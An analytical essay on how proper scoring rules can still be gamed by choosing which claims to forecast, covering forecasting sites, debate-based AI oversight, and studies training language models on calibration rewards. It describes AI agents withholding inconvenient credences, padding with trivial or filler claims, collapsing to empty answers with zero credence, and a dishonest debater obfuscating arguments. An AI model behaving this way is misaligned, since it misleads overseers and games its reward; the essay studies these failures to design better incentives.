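A proper scoring rule gives a speaker a reason to report their real credence once they have agreed to put a number on a claim, but it doesn't limit which claims they choose. A speaker can therefore be honest in every number they give and still earn a good record by giving numbers only for easy claims. This selective forecasting can protect them from being proved wrong as well as hedging with "probably" did.

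Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.95 that the test server will be ready on Monday, 0.9 that the database vendor will reply this week, and 0.6 that the migration will meet its deadline. The manager judges the agent by its average Brier loss. An honest report of p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), so the expected losses for the three claims are 0.0475, 0.09 and 0.24, an average of 0.126. If the agent declines to give a figure for the migration, the one the manager needed, its expected average improves to 0.069.

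Once the agent drops the migration claim, the vendor claim is worse than the new average, so dropping it too lowers the average to 0.0475. An agent that keeps reasoning this way ends up answering only the claim it is surest of.

### An average rewards silence

Sempere and Lawsen prove a general version of this. If a forecaster's average Brier loss is a(1 − a), with a no greater than one half, and she only wants a low average, she should skip every question whose probability lies between a and 1 − a, even if she knows that probability exactly. Superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project data averaged roughly 0.09, which is 0.1 × 0.9, so a forecaster with that average should answer only when the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9. The lower her average, the narrower the range of probabilities she should answer on. An agent with an average of 0.09 and a well-founded credence of 0.8 in the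 migration expects a Brier loss of 0.16 if it states that credence, which is above its average.

The second theorem identifies reports that are certain to worsen an agent's average penalty. If the average is b², any report between b and 1 − b raises it, whether the claim proves true or false. For an average of 0.09, b is 0.3, so a report of 0.4 receives a penalty of at least 0.16, and a report of 0.5 always receives 0.25. This agent can't protect its average by reporting 0.5, but it can do so by making no report, if that is allowed.

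Letting forecasters choose their questions has some merit. Sempere and Lawsen cite Philip Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to improve the forecast, and accept that selection may direct attention to the right questions. On a site with thousands of forecasters, somebody else will probably answer a question that one person skips. But the manager has only one agent, and it may be the only party that knows how the migration is going.

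Some sites try to adjust for question difficulty with a relative score, the forecaster's loss minus the crowd's. Sempere and Lawsen's third theorem shows that averaging these scores still rewards forecasters for choosing which questions to answer. To get the best average, a forecaster should answer only when she expects to beat the crowd by more than she usually does. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5 per cent chance and she knows that it will not happen. Reporting 0 beats the crowd by 0.05², or 0.0025. (The paper gives half that figure, apparently by mistake.) Good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so a good forecaster who corrected the crowd here would worsen her average.

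### A total rewards trivia

Sempere and Lawsen point out that adding up the relative scores instead of averaging them removes this problem. Answering a question then helps her whenever she expects to beat the crowd, even by a small margin. But a manager with only one agent has no crowd to compare it with, and so needs another benchmark.

Suppose each claim earns 0.25 minus its Brier loss, so that a report of 0.5 earns nothing. The expected gain from an honest report is:

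0.25 − p(1 − p) = (p − 0.5)²

This is never negative, so silence no longer improves the score. But the gain is largest for claims that nobody doubts. The agent earns 0.01 for its credence of 0.6 in the migration and 0.25 for predicting that 2 March will follow 1 March, so one trivial prediction adds as much to the total as 25 honest answers to questions like the manager's. An agent with limited time would score highest by spending it on trivial claims, and a language model trained on such a total could raise its reward by padding its answers with them.

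The manager can improve on this by writing down their own credence, c, and scoring the agent by the manager's loss minus the agent's loss. If the agent honestly reports its credence, p, its expected score is (p − c)². The manager and the agent are both certain about 2 March, so that prediction scores zero. If the manager gives the migration 0.9 and the agent gives it 0.6, the agent expects to score 0.09. The agent now does best to put numbers on claims where it has grounds to disagree with the manager.

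The agent can still choose disagreements that don't matter. If the manager gives some detail of the vendor's office layout a 0.1 chance of being true, and the agent knows from the floor plan that it is true, the agent can earn 0.79 by reporting 0.99. The agent might also mislead the manager and then get credit for the correction, much as forecasters who speak twice can mislead each other.

Scoring forecasters against a crowd creates a different problem, which Sempere and Lawsen describe in their fourth theorem. They define the relative score as a forecaster's Brier loss minus the average of the other forecasters' losses. Someone who knows nothing about a question can then expect to gain by entering the average of the other forecasts. For example, if three people report 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a fourth who copies their average of 0.7 will have a lower loss than their average loss, whatever the outcome.

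| Outcome | Average loss of the three | Copier's loss | Copier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.117 | 0.090 | 0.027 |
| False | 0.517 | 0.490 | 0.027 |

The gain equals the variance of the three reports, so the copier benefits whenever they differ, whatever the outcome. Sempere and Lawsen worry that copying makes the crowd's forecast slow to respond to news, because people who copy forecasts on many questions rarely come back to update them.

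The result depends on comparing the copier's loss with the average loss. If the comparison is with the median loss, as it is on GJ Open, a copier gains almost nothing. On a yes-or-no question, the forecaster with the middle credence has the median loss, so copying that credence scores about zero, the same as skipping the question.

A forecaster can also improve her relative score by making the crowd's forecasts worse. Sempere and Lawsen describe one who opens many fake accounts and uses them to enter bad forecasts on the questions she has answered. The manager should be equally wary of a benchmark built from reports by other copies of the agent.

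### Choosing an easier proposition

Even if the manager insists on a number for the migration, the agent may be able to choose what the number is about.

| Proposition | Agent's credence | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| The migration will finish by 1 March | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| It will finish by 1 June | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| It will finish eventually | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| It will finish at 14:07 on 9 February | 0.001 | 0.001 |

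All four credences may be honest, but the agent can still protect its average score by weakening the claim, since a later deadline is easier to meet, or by making it extremely specific and giving it a probability near zero. A manager who watched only for weak claims would miss the second method.

The agent could also choose a claim that nobody will ever resolve. A statement like "I give a 0.95 chance that the new database will be a sound basis for growth" will never affect the agent's score. It is worse than an ordinary hedge because the number suggests that the agent has something at stake.

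A speaker can be vague without evading. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for the birthday of one of the researchers, with instructions to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The real date is in autumn, and a model that knew only this would have done better to answer "sometime in autumn". The manager wants to prevent a vague answer only when the agent could have given a more precise one.

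One way to stop a speaker from choosing an easier claim is to ask for probabilities that cover every outcome. The agent might give the migration a 0.6 chance of finishing by 1 March, 0.2 of finishing later in March, 0.15 of finishing in April or May, and 0.05 of taking longer. The manager can add the first three to get a 0.95 chance of finishing before 1 June, but the agent can no longer offer that number in place of the 0.6. A proper score for the full set gives the agent a reason to report its honest probability for every period. An agent that knows little can spread its probabilities across the periods.

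The manager still has to choose the periods and write the proposition, and should also watch for repetition. An agent could collect credit for both "by 1 June" and "by 2 June", which are almost the same claim. Metaculus deals with this by giving less weight to tournament questions that are highly correlated with others.

### Giving silence a credence

The manager can decide in advance to score a default credence, c, whenever the agent declines to give a credence for a claim on a fixed, agreed list. Staying silent is then equivalent to reporting c. If the agent's credence is p, this adds (p − c)² to its expected loss, so staying silent never gives a better expected score than reporting p.

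Here is how the different arrangements treat the agent with credences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6.

| Scoring arrangement | Answers all three | Skips the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss over the claims it answered | 0.126 | 0.069 |
| Average loss, default of 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.129 |
| Average loss, default of 0.9 | 0.126 | 0.156 |
| Total of 0.25 minus each loss (higher is better) | 0.373 | 0.363 |

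A default of 0.5 carries very little penalty for silence about the migration. The base rate is usually a better default, because it penalizes silence only when the speaker's belief differs from what the manager could have assumed. Suppose eight of the company's last ten migrations finished on time, so the manager sets c at 0.8. An agent that knows nothing else about this migration loses nothing by staying silent. An agent that has seen the trial runs fail and privately believes 0.3 expects an extra penalty of 0.25 if it stays silent.

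If the agent has already said "probably", the manager might instead use the value for that word in an agreed table, such as 0.75. Either way, the commitment store should mark the entry as a default so that nobody mistakes it for the agent's stated belief.

Sempere and Lawsen similarly recommend that forecasting sites either require an answer to every question or enter the crowd's median for anyone who hasn't given one. They note that the median default would penalise people who leave a bad crowd forecast uncorrected, and would save forecasters from copying the median by hand. But they add that it doesn't reward the people who forecast first.

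A default does not remove an agent's outside interests. If the agent wants the manager to be optimistic and the default is high, say 0.8, the agent can stay silent and let it stand. Silence then gets the same score as a false report of 0.8, but the manager may resent a misleading number and forgive silence, which gives the agent a reason to say nothing.

### Who fixes the list?

The guarantee against silence holds only if the agent can't change the list. Suppose it answers all three questions honestly, then adds seven claims that it is 0.99 sure of. Its expected average score falls from 0.126 to 0.045, although it has told the manager nothing important that is new.

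If the manager writes the list, they may leave out what matters most. For example, the agent might know that the backup files are damaged, while the manager has no reason to ask about them. Using the milestones in the project plan helps, because neither side chose them with the score in mind. But any list written in advance will still miss some questions that come up later.

In a dialogue, the manager could add a claim to the list whenever the agent hedges one. This would give the agent a reason to say less, so the manager also needs the right to question it, with a default that applies if the agent answers "No commitment".

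A catch-all claim could cover some of the remaining gap. The manager might add "A problem that is not on this list will delay the migration by more than a week" and set the default at 0.2, based on past projects. An agent that knows about the damaged backups and puts the probability at 0.9 would expect to lose an extra 0.49 by staying silent. If it reports 0.9, the manager still doesn't know what is wrong, but can ask why the figure is so high. The weakness is that people may later argue about whether the problem was already on the list, which would make the claim hard to resolve.

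### What forecasting platforms do about skipped questions

Forecasting sites also have to choose between averages, totals and defaults, and most combine them. On GJ Open, a forecaster's place in a themed competition depends on the total of their relative scores. A skipped question counts as zero, and forecasters "aren't penalized" for it, according to the site. But the profile page prominently shows a plain average of Brier scores over the questions a person answered. Anyone who cares about that average has the incentive Sempere and Lawsen describe, to skip hard questions. Forecasters can't delete a forecast or withdraw from a question once they have answered it, so they can't drop questions that are going badly.

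A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds GJ Open's software, defended this approach in an online reply to Sempere and Lawsen. Posting as BenRoesch, he argued that forecasters don't need to be made to answer every question, because skipping one is in effect the same as getting the median score. This gives them a reason to answer where they think they can improve on the crowd, which is what the company wants. He conceded that the incentives are imperfect in some cases, but said getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem. INFER, the forerunner of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, likewise told forecasters they could skip questions if they felt unable to make an informed judgement.

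In its tournaments, Metaculus used to give forecasters a relative score of zero for the days before their first forecast, which in effect assigned them the crowd's median that day as a default credence. But the crowd's forecast is very hard to beat. In an essay on its scoring changes, Metaculus says that most forecasters had negative relative scores, which many found demoralising and which discouraged people from entering tournaments.

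Since March 2024, tournaments have used Peer scores, which compare a forecaster's log score with the average log score of the others. A skipped question still counts as zero, but zero is now the average forecaster's score instead of the median forecast's. Metaculus explains that the crowd's combined forecast does better than most individuals and therefore has a positive Peer score. Copying it is now better than skipping the question. To prevent copying, many tournament questions hide the crowd's forecast at first.

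The tournament prize pool gives people a further reason to answer. Each person's share is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, so someone with twice the total gets four times the money. Metaculus says this encourages people to forecast early and on every question. It describes the method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. With only a few, squaring the total could reward gambling, because an unusually high total raises the prize more than an unusually low one reduces it.

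The site has had more difficulty with its medals for accuracy, which are meant to be open to people who answer relatively few questions. In its essay, Metaculus says it first ranked users by their average Peer score and found that the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. It then required 30 questions, and all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. It solved this by adding imaginary questions with a score of zero until everybody had at least 40.

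That version still discouraged people from joining a question late. Suppose someone with an average Peer score of 20 on 40 questions forecast another question for only the second half of its life and did as well as usual. They would score 10 on that question because they had no forecast in the first half, and their average would fall to about 19.8. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the site now divides a user's total Peer score by their total coverage. Coverage is the proportion of a question's life for which the user had a forecast, so the late question counts as 0.5 and the average stays at 20. Total coverage below 30 counts as 30, so a user who scores 60 points on each of five questions, each forecast for its whole life, gets 10 points instead of 60.

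These changes deal well with luck but only partly with selection. Once users have passed the minimum, they can still protect their average by skipping questions on which they expect to score below it. Metaculus acknowledges in the essay that an average may discourage strategic users from answering some questions. It also gives separate medals for a total score, which adds up how far each forecast beats a report of 0.5. That total could reward trivial claims, but forecasters don't write the questions as they forecast, and moderators review new ones.

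### Putting a price on "I don't know"

An alternative to a default is to let the agent decline without penalty but deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose this for tests of language models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

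They suggest stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with credence p in its best answer therefore expects:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. The paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. Several national exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind.

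The agent never states a number, but declining to answer now reveals something about its credence. Suppose the manager asks whether the migration will finish by 1 March and sets t at 0.75. An agent that answers "yes" shows that its credence is above 0.75. One that says "I don't know" shows that its credence is below 0.75 for both "yes" and "no", so its credence that the migration will finish on time is between 0.25 and 0.75.

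The manager can narrow down the speaker's credence by repeating the question at other thresholds. But Schervish showed that the Brier score already works like a total over evenly weighted thresholds, so asking for the credence directly gets the same information in one question.

A single threshold is simpler to use, and Kalai and colleagues value it because a model doesn't have to make unnatural statements, such as that it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if, at each threshold, it gives the most useful answer in which it has at least that much confidence. A tester can check this by comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers at different thresholds. They support the proposal with a short proof but leave open whether existing models behave this way.

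The inference from silence depends on the agent caring only about its points. With t at 0.75, an agent that believes 0.8 gives up an expected 0.2 points by saying "I don't know", and it will do so if hiding its view is worth more than that. The threshold also gives the agent a reason to be vague, since its confidence in "sometime this spring" may exceed 0.75 when its confidence in "by 1 March" does not. A vague answer can be the right response, but only if the marking scheme sets how much it is worth. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores the size of errors and the degree of uncertainty.

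### Letting the opponent or a lottery choose

If the agent has too much freedom to choose which claims to put a number on, the manager can choose instead. The agent first makes its full case for the migration plan, and the manager then picks the statements for which the agent must give credences. The agent can't leave out the deadline, because it doesn't know which statements the manager will pick.

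A hostile opponent could use this power to make the agent look bad by selecting only claims with a true probability near 0.5, where even a perfect forecaster loses about 0.25 per claim. Honesty is still the agent's best strategy, but the manager should compare the agent's loss with someone else's on the same claims.

A lottery is fairer to the agent, and a random audit works in much the same way. But the usefulness of a random draw depends on which statements the report contains. Suppose it contains 36 routine statements and four important ones. If the manager draws five at random, there is a 57 per cent chance that none of the important ones is chosen. The agent can raise that chance by adding routine statements. The manager could make important statements more likely to be selected, but would first have to recognise them.

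A more serious weakness appears when the speaker constructs the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a method of supervising AI systems in which two of them debate a question too hard for a human judge. In an earlier version, one debater broke its answer into smaller claims and the opponent chose which to challenge. They repeated this until they reached a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

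A dishonest debater could defeat this by choosing subclaims that nobody can check. For example, it might claim that a very large number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so they know the argument is wrong somewhere. But finding the faulty range would mean finding a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. The honest opponent can only pick a range at random, so it would do no better than a lottery. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

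### Separating the claims from the numbers

Their solution is to have one debater choose the claims and the other give the probabilities. The debate runs as follows.

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability for that answer.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks the answer into subclaims that are supposed to settle it.
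3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is to be true.
4. The prover gains if the probabilities for the subclaims bear out what it said in step 2, and loses if they point the other way.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2, starting with the estimator's probability for that subclaim. At the last level, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

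Suppose the estimator gives the migration a 0.9 chance of success, but its later probabilities for the individual stages imply only 0.6. A prover that has said "too high" gains an average of 0.3 times that round's weight, and the estimator loses the same amount. The prover still chooses where the debate goes, but it gains from that choice only by finding a mistake in the estimator's probabilities.

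This removes the advantage of an obfuscated argument. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims and both sides know that exactly one is false, though neither knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and still give the main claim a probability of 0, because its estimates can account for exactly one subclaim being false. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 0.9 is too high, it has a 0.1 chance of gaining 0.9 and a 0.9 chance of losing 0.1, which average to zero. The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw, as long as it gives probabilities that the prover can't improve on.

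Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always do this, on average over the questions, with a limited amount of computing power beyond the prover's. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if doubt of up to ε about each subclaim creates doubt of at most ρ × ε about the conclusion. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most did. Somebody would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change that conclusion, so ρ is 4.

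An argument in which each of 20 steps has to hold is much less stable, with a ρ of 20. An estimator could give each step a 0.95 probability of being right but also give a probability of 1 to one of them failing, which leaves the conclusion with a probability of 0. Even if the argument is sound, the prover might be unable to show that any of these probabilities is wrong, and the method would then reject a true conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because the method can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. The prover has to find another argument, such as one that rests on many separate pieces of evidence.

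The method can also require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The results are mathematical, with no experiments on real debaters. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability differently.

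The most important restriction for the manager is that the proof assumes the estimator can use the prover's own abilities, as a second copy of the same model might. If a human contractor has seen the damaged backups and the estimator has not, the estimator may in good faith give the migration a high probability. The contractor can then build an argument from subclaims that never mention the backups, and the theorem does not guarantee that the estimator will notice the omission.

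## Do language models scored on their credences commit honestly?

Developers can train a language model with a proper scoring rule. The model answers the same question several times, a program scores each response, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. After such training, a model's credences are usually much closer to how often it is right. Whether its answers are also useful depends on what else the reward covers, because a model that writes its own answer also chooses the claim that the program scores.

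### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Many developers train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, this reward encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked for a credence, q, with every answer and subtracted its Brier loss:

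reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With a credence of 0.9, a correct answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one paragraph from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a credence. For comparison, they trained a second copy on correctness alone and asked for its credences only when they tested it. They also tested both copies on six tasks not used in training, including trivia, school mathematics and graduate-level science.

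| Reward used in training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Damani and colleagues measured calibration error by sorting the answers into ten bands by credence. They averaged the gap between credence and the share of correct answers in each band, giving more weight to bands with more answers. On HotpotQA, the Brier term nearly eliminated this error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

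Well-calibrated credences can still be uninformative, so we also need to check the Brier loss. A model that gave every answer a credence of 0.62 would have a loss of about 0.24. The model trained with the Brier term had a loss of 0.21, and the one trained on correctness alone had 0.37, the same as if it had given every answer a credence of 1. So most of the improvement came from no longer giving near-certain credences, and a smaller part from distinguishing good answers from bad ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer from the model trained with the Brier term, the correct answer has the higher credence about 69 per cent of the time. For the model trained on correctness alone, the figure is 50 per cent, the same as chance.

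The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained for correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

On unfamiliar tasks, the model's error was 0.21, less than half that of the correctness-only model but seven times the figure for HotpotQA. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question on these tasks, the model's credences in answers that couldn't all be right often added up to more than 1. Error was also higher on unfamiliar tasks after training on mathematics problems, at 0.25 compared with 0.10 on mathematics. A software company's database migration would probably also be an unfamiliar task, unless the developer had trained the agent on past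 projects.

The gains also vary with the model. Qwen3-8B, from a newer family, had an error of 0.23 on HotpotQA with the Brier term and 0.36 without it.

### Why the likeliest answer wins

Suppose the manager asks the agent on which day the migration will finish. The agent gives 1 March a chance of 0.5 and 2 March a chance of 0.2. If the agent were rewarded only for its Brier score, it would do best to answer "30 February" with a credence of 0. That date doesn't exist, so the answer is certain to be wrong, and a credence of 0 in a wrong answer earns the best possible score.

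Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they further trained their correctness-trained model on the Brier term alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with a credence of 0, which brought both its accuracy and its Brier loss to zero.

The reward for correctness removes this escape. The Brier rule is proper, so whatever answer the model gives, its best credence is the chance, p, that the answer is correct. It then expects to earn p for correctness and to lose p(1 − p) in Brier loss:

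expected reward = p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best to give its likeliest answer and report its credence honestly.

The log score doesn't have this property. Adding it to the correctness reward gives an honest model an expected reward of:

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The table compares the three rewards when the agent reports its credence honestly.

| Answer | Chance of being correct | Brier only | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and log |
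|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 2 March | 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 30 February | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the log score, an answer that is certainly wrong beats any answer with less than about a 65 per cent chance of being correct.

The theorem covers proper rules in general. For any credence q, the penalty if the answer is correct must not exceed the penalty if it is wrong by more than the reward for correctness. Under the Brier rule, the difference is (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q. This is never more than 1, so a reward of 1 is just enough. Under the log rule, the difference is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed reward is enough. A developer who still wanted the log score could restrict credences to between 0.01 and 0.99. The difference would then be at most 4.6, and a reward of 4.6 for a correct answer would restore the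 incentive.

Damani and colleagues tested the log score on a guessing game in which the model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt mentioned that the model could answer −1, which was never correct, with a credence of 0. After training with the log score, the model did this almost every time. After training with the Brier score, it made real guesses and got 34.4 per cent right, with a calibration error of 0.02.

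On HotpotQA, the log score caused no such collapse. Accuracy was 59.5 per cent and calibration error was 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier score. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. Another possible reason is that nobody told the HotpotQA model about the escape, and training can only reinforce responses that a model happens to produce.

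The theorem also depends on how the marker defines a correct answer. HotpotQA accepts only an exact match with the reference answer, so a vague answer earns nothing. In a dialogue, the marker might accept "sometime in March" as well as "1 March". The vaguer answer would have a higher p, so a reward of p² would encourage the agent to be vague. The manager would still have to specify how precise the answer must be.

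### Training on different proper rules

When the question is a fixed yes-or-no claim, the model can't choose an easier answer, so the log score is safe to use. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five strictly proper rules in this setting. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026, and the model saw summaries of news articles published up to early December 2025. The model made eight forecasts for each question, and training favoured those that scored better than their average.

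Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, they used two rules from the "beta" family. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 0.5. In the table, "pairs ranked correctly" is the share of pairs in which the event that happened had a higher forecast than the one that didn't. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model writes.

| Rule used in training | Brier loss | Log score | Calibration error | Pairs ranked correctly | Average tokens |
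|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 74.1% | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 75.1% | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 73.5% | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 73.7% | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 73.7% | 2,692 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 72.5% | 663 |

Training with each of the five rules lowered the model's Brier loss by more than chance would easily explain, though the evidence is weaker for Beta(8,8). About 28.5 per cent of the events happened, and giving every event that probability would have produced a loss of 0.204. Compared with that baseline, the untrained model was already a decent forecaster, and training made it somewhat better.

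The differences between the rules are less certain, because Turtel and colleagues trained only one model with each rule in the main comparison, and random choices in training can make a second run turn out differently. When they repeated the log and Brier training three times each, the log models had the lower average loss, 0.1651 against 0.1662, which reverses the order in the table. Runs with the same rule differed from each other by more than this gap. The log models again had the lower average calibration error, although the worst log run had a higher error than the best Brier run.

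Turtel and colleagues found a more stable difference when they used a statistical model to divide forecasting errors into bias, noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and missing information. Across the repeated runs, the Brier models' forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log models' had less bias and noise. Someone who averages many forecasts might prefer the Brier models, because averaging reduces noise, but someone who acts on a single forecast might prefer the log models.

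The comparison is also limited because the models wrote responses of very different lengths, so some used more computation than others, and because Turtel and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each rule. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software built the questions, so the company has a commercial interest in evidence that this kind of training works.

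### Choosing from a fixed set of credences

Training by trial and error is an indirect way to improve a credence, because it scores only the numbers that the model happens to write. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probability that the model, after answering and writing "Confidence:", assigns to each number from 0 to 100 as its next token. Training directly lowers the average of the Brier losses for these numbers, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model would write "90" with probability 0.6 and "50" with probability 0.4, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.586.

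Li and colleagues prove that the model does best to put all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being correct. This is because reporting q when the true chance is p adds (q − p)² to the expected loss, and the nearest number makes that smallest. The result also holds for a coarser scale. If the digits 0 to 9 stand for equally spaced credences from 0 to 1, a model with a 0.7 chance of being correct should write 6, which stands for 0.667. Rounding on this scale adds at most about 0.003 to the expected loss.

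Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained on HotpotQA. Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA and from 0.23 to 0.13 on average across four unfamiliar tests. Ministral-8B's fell from 0.68 to 0.10 on HotpotQA and from 0.38 to 0.21 across the other four. Qwen2.5-7B's fell much less, from 0.63 to 0.42 on HotpotQA, even though the best possible report was the same for all three models. A proper rule determines the best report, but training may not teach a model to give it.

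The training also helped when Li and colleagues asked the models for confidence in words ("high", "medium" or "low") instead of numbers. The trained models' words separated correct from wrong answers better than the untrained models' words did. This doesn't show that people would read the words as the models used them.

### When the model chooses its own claims

A model that writes a biography decides how many claims to make and which ones. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained models with five published methods for making answers more accurate. Three score the claims in long answers, and two score short answers. None scores credences, but the results show what happens when a model can add claims or leave them out.

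One method, FactGRPO, relies mainly on this reward:

number of supported claims / (1 + total number of claims)

A separate program extracts the claims and looks for supporting evidence on the web. Suppose a biography makes ten claims about its subject and eight have support. Its reward is 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds ten true claims about the town where the subject was born, the reward rises to 18/21, or 0.86. The full reward also has a term for relevance, but it contributes little. Amatya and colleagues call true but irrelevant claims filler, and found that the average reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography.

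Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was for. The reward does give credit for filler, but their experiment doesn't show that training increased it. Filler appeared in 36 per cent of the FactGRPO model's biographies, which was at the low end of the range for methods that gave long answers. The model also made fewer claims per biography than the untrained one, 25.4 against 27.6. A longer run might show an increase, since they used about a tenth of the published amount of training. The filler counts may also be too high, because when two of the researchers checked a sample of claims by hand, they agreed with only 55 per cent of the automatic judgements that a claim was irrelevant.

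Other methods produced shorter answers or more refusals. A model trained with FAITH, which scores short answers, often replied in a single word. It had the highest share of supported claims, 37.4 per cent against 35.1 for the untrained model, but averaged only 0.6 claims per biography. A model trained with FLAME declined 85.1 per cent of one set of short factual questions, up from 81.2. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 18.1 to 21.5 per cent, while the share of all questions it got right fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.2 per cent. A measure that counts only the claims or answers a model gives overrates both models, though the FLAME differences are small.

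### Charging for each claim

A developer can discourage doubtful claims by charging for every claim. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to split its answer into separate claims and give a credence for each one. In the last stage of training, each claim earns:

y − 0.6

A true claim therefore gains 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6. A claim with probability p of being true has an expected reward of p − 0.6, so including it raises the model's expected reward only if p is above 0.6. Without the charge, every claim with any chance of being true would be worth including. With a charge of 1, even a claim certain to be true would gain nothing, and Liu and Wang found that this setting made the model write too little.

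The charge does not discourage filler, because a true claim about the subject's home town still earns 0.4, the same as a true claim about the subject. Liu and Wang therefore use another model to judge whether the answer is relevant, whether each claim can be checked, and whether the claims match the reasoning that produced them. An answer that fails any test gets a reward of −1. The relevance test seems to look at the answer as a whole, so a little filler might still pass.

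With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of supported claims rose from 74.5 to 90.2 per cent on one test and from 45.7 to 65.9 per cent on biographies. On a third test, FactBench, it reached 84.4 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent for the method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. Part of the gain may come from making fewer claims, because the system drops those with a credence below 0.8 before it writes the final answer. Liu and Wang report that the answers still covered about as many of the facts on a reference list as the untrained model's did. The calibration error of the credences fell from 0.162 to 0.136 on FactBench but rose from 0.124 to 0.189 on biographies. This comparison isn't quite like for like, because the untrained model's credences came from its token probabilities.

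Liu and Wang also tried adding a Brier term to the reward for each claim, as Damani and colleagues had done for single answers. This worked badly, with about 95 per cent of the credences ending up above 0.9. They give two reasons. As the model improved, most of its claims were true, so high credences were usually rewarded. Training also compared whole answers that made different claims, and differences in how many claims were true outweighed differences in how well the credences matched the truth of the claims.

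The formula they print has a further problem. It gives each claim the following reward:

y + 1 − (y − q)² − 0.6

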